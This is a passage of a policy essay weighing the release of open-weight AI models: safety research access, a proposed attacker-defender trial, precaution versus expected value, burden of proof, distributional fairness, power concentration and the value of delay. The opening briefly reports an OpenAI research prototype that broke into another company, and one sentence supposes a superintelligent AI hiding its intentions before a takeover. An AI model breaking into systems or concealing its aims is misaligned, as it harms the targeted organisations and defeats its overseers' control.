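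OpenAI made such an arrangement after the Hugging Face attack, bringing in two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. They plan to publish the terms and scope of their work along with their findings. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. This was sensible for a model that had just broken into another company, but it means that other scientists cannot repeat the assessment on the same model.

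Some research that requires access to weights doesn't depend on a company releasing them, because researchers can train their own models. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained small models to study data filtering. Few researchers outside the largest companies could afford to do the same with a frontier model.

Safety research is therefore a strong reason to have open models of many sizes, but a weaker one to publish every new frontier model. Researchers can already experiment on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. How much another release helps them depends on what abilities, flaws or safeguards it has that existing open models lack. It is fair to judge this benefit, like the risk, by what the release adds to what is already available.

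### A measurement that would settle it

A trial could test whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. Skilled teams would attack and defend copies of the same realistic networks under three conditions: neither side has the model, only the defenders have it through a closed service, or both sides have the weights. The defenders would need several weeks to find and repair flaws before the attacks begin, and some should be small organisations with one overworked administrator.

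Suppose the attackers broke into 30 of 100 networks in the first condition, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. These results would support both the supporters' claim that a release helps defenders more than attackers, since break-ins fall from 30 to 25, and the critics' claim that trusted access is better, since it brings them down to 15. Repeating the third condition after a four-month delay would show how much of the difference between the second and third conditions a head start can recover.

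Researchers could also measure what Glasswing achieved by taking the flaws its partners found before 25 August, the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and having GLM-5.3 search the same versions of the software. For each flaw that GLM-5.3 rediscovered and could exploit, they would check how many computers were still running the unrepaired version that day. Anthropic has already published a digital fingerprint of each open-source flaw it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders will be able to check that nobody changed the details afterwards. The restriction gave real protection if most computers had the repair by then, but if few did, it mostly added to the list of flaws to fix.

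## Disagreements that facts would not settle

Even if researchers measured everything that would follow from a release, some people would still disagree about whether to publish the weights. One test for this kind of disagreement is whether both sides would still choose differently if they accepted the same numbers. If they would, their dispute is at least partly about values, not only about facts.

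The test is easy to get wrong because people often keep using their own estimates instead of the ones they were asked to assume. Someone asked to assume that a release would cause 50 deaths might reject it because they still expect 500. Asking for their reasons usually reveals this.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose publishing a model's weights would certainly save 2,000 lives through better medicine but would also carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is a million divided by 1,000, or 1,000, which is fewer than the lives saved, so someone who goes by expected value would publish. A precautionary rule to avoid the worst possible outcome would forbid publishing, because a million deaths are worse than losing the 2,000 people the model would have saved.

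The disagreement is about how bad a death is when it is part of a catastrophe. Anyone who counts a pandemic death as more than twice as bad as one of the other deaths should withhold the model. One reason to give pandemic deaths this extra weight is that losing a million people at once could also destroy hospitals and governments. But that reason is partly factual. If the collapse of hospitals would kill another 1.5 million people, the expected deaths rise to 2,500, and withholding also has the higher expected value.

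The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, objects that there are risks on all sides, so a rule against every possible harm would also forbid doing nothing. In the example, withholding the model leads to 2,000 deaths. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, likewise argues that a lopsided burden of proof leads to extreme conclusions. He prefers expected values, but thinks they still justify being very cautious about new and transformative technologies.

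Defenders of precaution have a more careful rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a version that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based on the work of John Rawls. It says to avoid the worst case only if three conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about what they would give up by playing safe.
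- The worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic.

The invented example meets only the last condition, so Gardiner's rule does not forbid the release. Real releases come closer to meeting the first condition, because nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a particular model leads to a pandemic. Whether they meet the second depends on the model. Giving up a large medical advance is a serious loss, but giving up a model slightly better than those already available may not be.

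Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range of probabilities. In the example, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 500. Experts who agree that the chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 can choose by expected value without an exact figure, but a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 includes 1 in 500 and so leaves the choice unclear. The best objection to relying on expected value is that estimates for rare disasters can easily be wrong by a factor of three, which would be enough to reverse the decision here.

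Some people would accept a small disaster as a warning. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a writer worried about superintelligent AI, is neutral on open weights for now. The writer expects AI to make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would kill few people and the government would ban open weights before a worse one. The writer does not apply this argument to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it was ready.

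The essay also gives the strongest counterargument: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that AI may become much more dangerous before any small attack happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that terrorists attempt a biological attack once every five years on average, and that the dangerous improvement takes one year. The chance of no attempt during that year would be 82 percent, or 45 percent if AI quadrupled the rate of attempts. Astral Codex Ten expects attacks to become more frequent as they become deadlier, and thinks hacking would alarm the public anyway. Whether a warning comes first is a question of fact, but the author's willingness to accept the first victims is a value judgement. Even after a ban, attackers would still have the models they had already downloaded.

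### Who has to prove their case

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The July letter puts it on the state, while Özcan and colleagues put it on the developer.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, agrees with the signatories. He argues that anyone who accuses China of dumping cheap models should provide evidence of underpricing and injury, as in other trade disputes. Otherwise, he says, the government could discourage the use of Chinese models just by creating vague "regulatory risk", and a ban would protect a small group of American companies from competition. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) also opposes broad precautionary rules and recommends regulating specific applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation works better for a medical product with a known seller than for a model on a criminal's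 own computer.

Part of the disagreement is about the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, A the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and B the loss from withholding a harmless one. Withholding has the lower expected cost when:

**p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)**

| Harm from publishing a dangerous model, compared with the loss from withholding a harmless one | Withhold if the chance of danger is above |
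|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent |
| 9 times as large | 10 percent |
| 99 times as large | 1 percent |

Two people who both want to minimise expected harm could demand very different amounts of proof because they disagree about how bad a pandemic would be or how much good the model would do, which are mostly factual questions.

Other people would disagree even if they accepted the same values of p, A and B. Some think a government should never forbid publication without strong proof, even when a ban would probably do slightly more good. The best reply is that a release also affects people who had no say in it. Others think nobody may expose strangers to a risk of death without their consent. But drivers do this every day, so the principle needs a limit on acceptable risk.

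As a compromise, the government could require developers to test their models but still have to show that the results justify a restriction. A developer has the model before anyone else and can usually test it most easily. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is compatible with this, since he does not want anyone to decide in advance that open models are more dangerous. The compromise leaves open what should happen when the results are unclear.

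### Who is harmed and who benefits

Suppose a release leaves each of a million people $100 better off, but fraudsters use the model to steal $50,000 from each of 1,000 victims. The gains total $100 million and the losses $50 million. Someone who cares about the total would publish the weights. Someone else could accept the same figures and still refuse, because they think a few people should not suffer serious losses so that many others can make small gains.

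If the people who gained compensated the victims in full, both groups might accept the release, and half of the gains would remain. But nobody has an obvious duty to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. Supporters who justify release by its total benefit therefore have a good reason to propose a compensation fund or compulsory insurance. Money would also be a poor remedy for some harms, such as sexual images made without the victim's consent.

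The people at risk are often not the ones building the models. Of the image-model variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96 percent depicted women. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the marginalised communities likely to be harmed by models are often underrepresented among developers, and that outside scrutiny, including from members of those communities, has revealed problems that developers missed. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to scrutinise models, but also to target the same people.

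A similar conflict exists between countries. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Xi Jinping's call to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". The concern is reasonable, even though China has an interest in spreading its own technology. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding these models may still be the safest course.

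Precaution can especially hurt poor people. Sunstein gives the example of genetically modified food, where strict rules to prevent the worst case might deprive people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of nutrition. The best reply is that a pandemic would spread to poor countries too, and many have fewer hospitals to cope with it. Their citizens have no vote on whether a company in Beijing or California releases or withholds a model.

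It also matters whether poor countries need the weights to get the benefits. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only economical way to provide basic security on that scale. This is a good argument for releasing small models, but a weaker one for releasing the largest, which most people would use through a hosting company anyway. If closed developers offered equally cheap and dependable access, much of the disagreement about fairness between countries would disappear, though countries that want to control the technology themselves would still object.

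### How much misuse to accept to limit concentrated power

Astral Codex Ten describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", and says open weights are valuable partly because they would help people keep their independence. People who share this fear of concentrated power may still disagree about how much harm to accept to prevent it.

Suppose that publishing frontier weights would cause 500 extra deaths a year for 20 years, but would reduce the chance of one company or government permanently controlling everyone else from 5 percent to 4 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the chances of permanent control. If we consider only these two effects, accepting 10,000 deaths for a reduction of one percentage point is worthwhile to someone who thinks permanent control would be at least as bad as a million deaths. Many people would say it is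 far worse, since it could affect billions of people for generations. Others would reply that death is irreversible, while people can overthrow a bad government. That reply assumes the control would not be permanent, so it partly disputes the facts of the example.

People also differ on whose power worries them. Konwinski worries about a handful of AI companies, while Amodei worries mainly about authoritarian governments. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. Stout replies that private developers already supply open-source software as a public good.

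Ball also argues that open models discourage investment in frontier AI. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert agrees that they reduce closed companies' profits and will slow their progress, but he considers this good for society because it leaves more time to deal with new capabilities. He and Ball disagree about whether the effect on investment is desirable, though that disagreement might still depend on a further fact, such as whether people would use the extra time well.

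Before deciding how much misuse to accept, people need to know whether open weights reduce concentration. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, while developers outside the top 20 went from 20 percent of downloads to more than half. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained share in 2025, which Longpre and colleagues think may be the start of a new concentration.

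The study shows how influence spreads among developers of open models, but not how much they take from closed companies. On that question, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most-used models in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. This is weak evidence about the whole market, because Longpre and colleagues found that OpenRouter has a limited group of users and that its figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere.

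*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) concludes that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase it. If this is still true, even someone who would accept many deaths to prevent tyranny has little reason to accept them for the sake of releasing a model's weights. A better test would be what closed companies do when a comparable open model appears. Lower prices and less restrictive terms would suggest that they had lost some power over their customers. If customers merely moved to a few Chinese developers and large cloud companies, the power would have shifted to those companies without spreading much.

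### The value of waiting

A developer that withholds a model can publish it later, but one that publishes it cannot take it back. This makes waiting valuable even to someone who goes only by expected value. Suppose a model would do 100 units of good if it is harmless and 300 units of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. Waiting three months for more tests would cost a tenth of the benefit:

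| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | +20 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is harmless | 0.8 × 90 | +72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and publish anyway | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 | +12 |

Publishing the weights now has a positive expected value, but waiting for test results is much better if the tests work. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting only loses some of the benefit. Real tests fall between these two cases. Waiting also helps less if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

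*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, gives another reason to wait. A model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. The company plans to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage, and to move quickly enough that what defenders learn still applies to current models. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot revise their training decisions once the weights are public, so they should assess the risks of an open release before they start building the model.

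Waiting can also close off options. Hedlin warns that if the United States does not make safer open-weight models a national priority, it will cede the global ecosystem to China. Companies that have built their products around Chinese models may not switch back later. Interconnects adds that heavy restrictions could make people think they no longer need to prepare, even though open models would eventually reach the same capabilities. If a company with closed models used the delay to gain control of the market, its dominance might be as hard to reverse as a release.

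Sunstein notes that delaying a regulation can give officials time to gather information, but that delay has drawbacks too. While a government waits for evidence about open weights, developers keep publishing them. A government that wants to be able to decide later may therefore have to require a pause before it knows whether one is necessary.

Much of the argument about waiting is factual, because it depends on how long the delay lasts and what would be hard to reverse afterwards. Z.ai probably did not lose its place in the market by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for 11 days, but a country's developers could lose theirs under a restriction lasting several years. Giving each restriction an expiry date could reduce that danger, because the government would have to justify renewing it with newer evidence.
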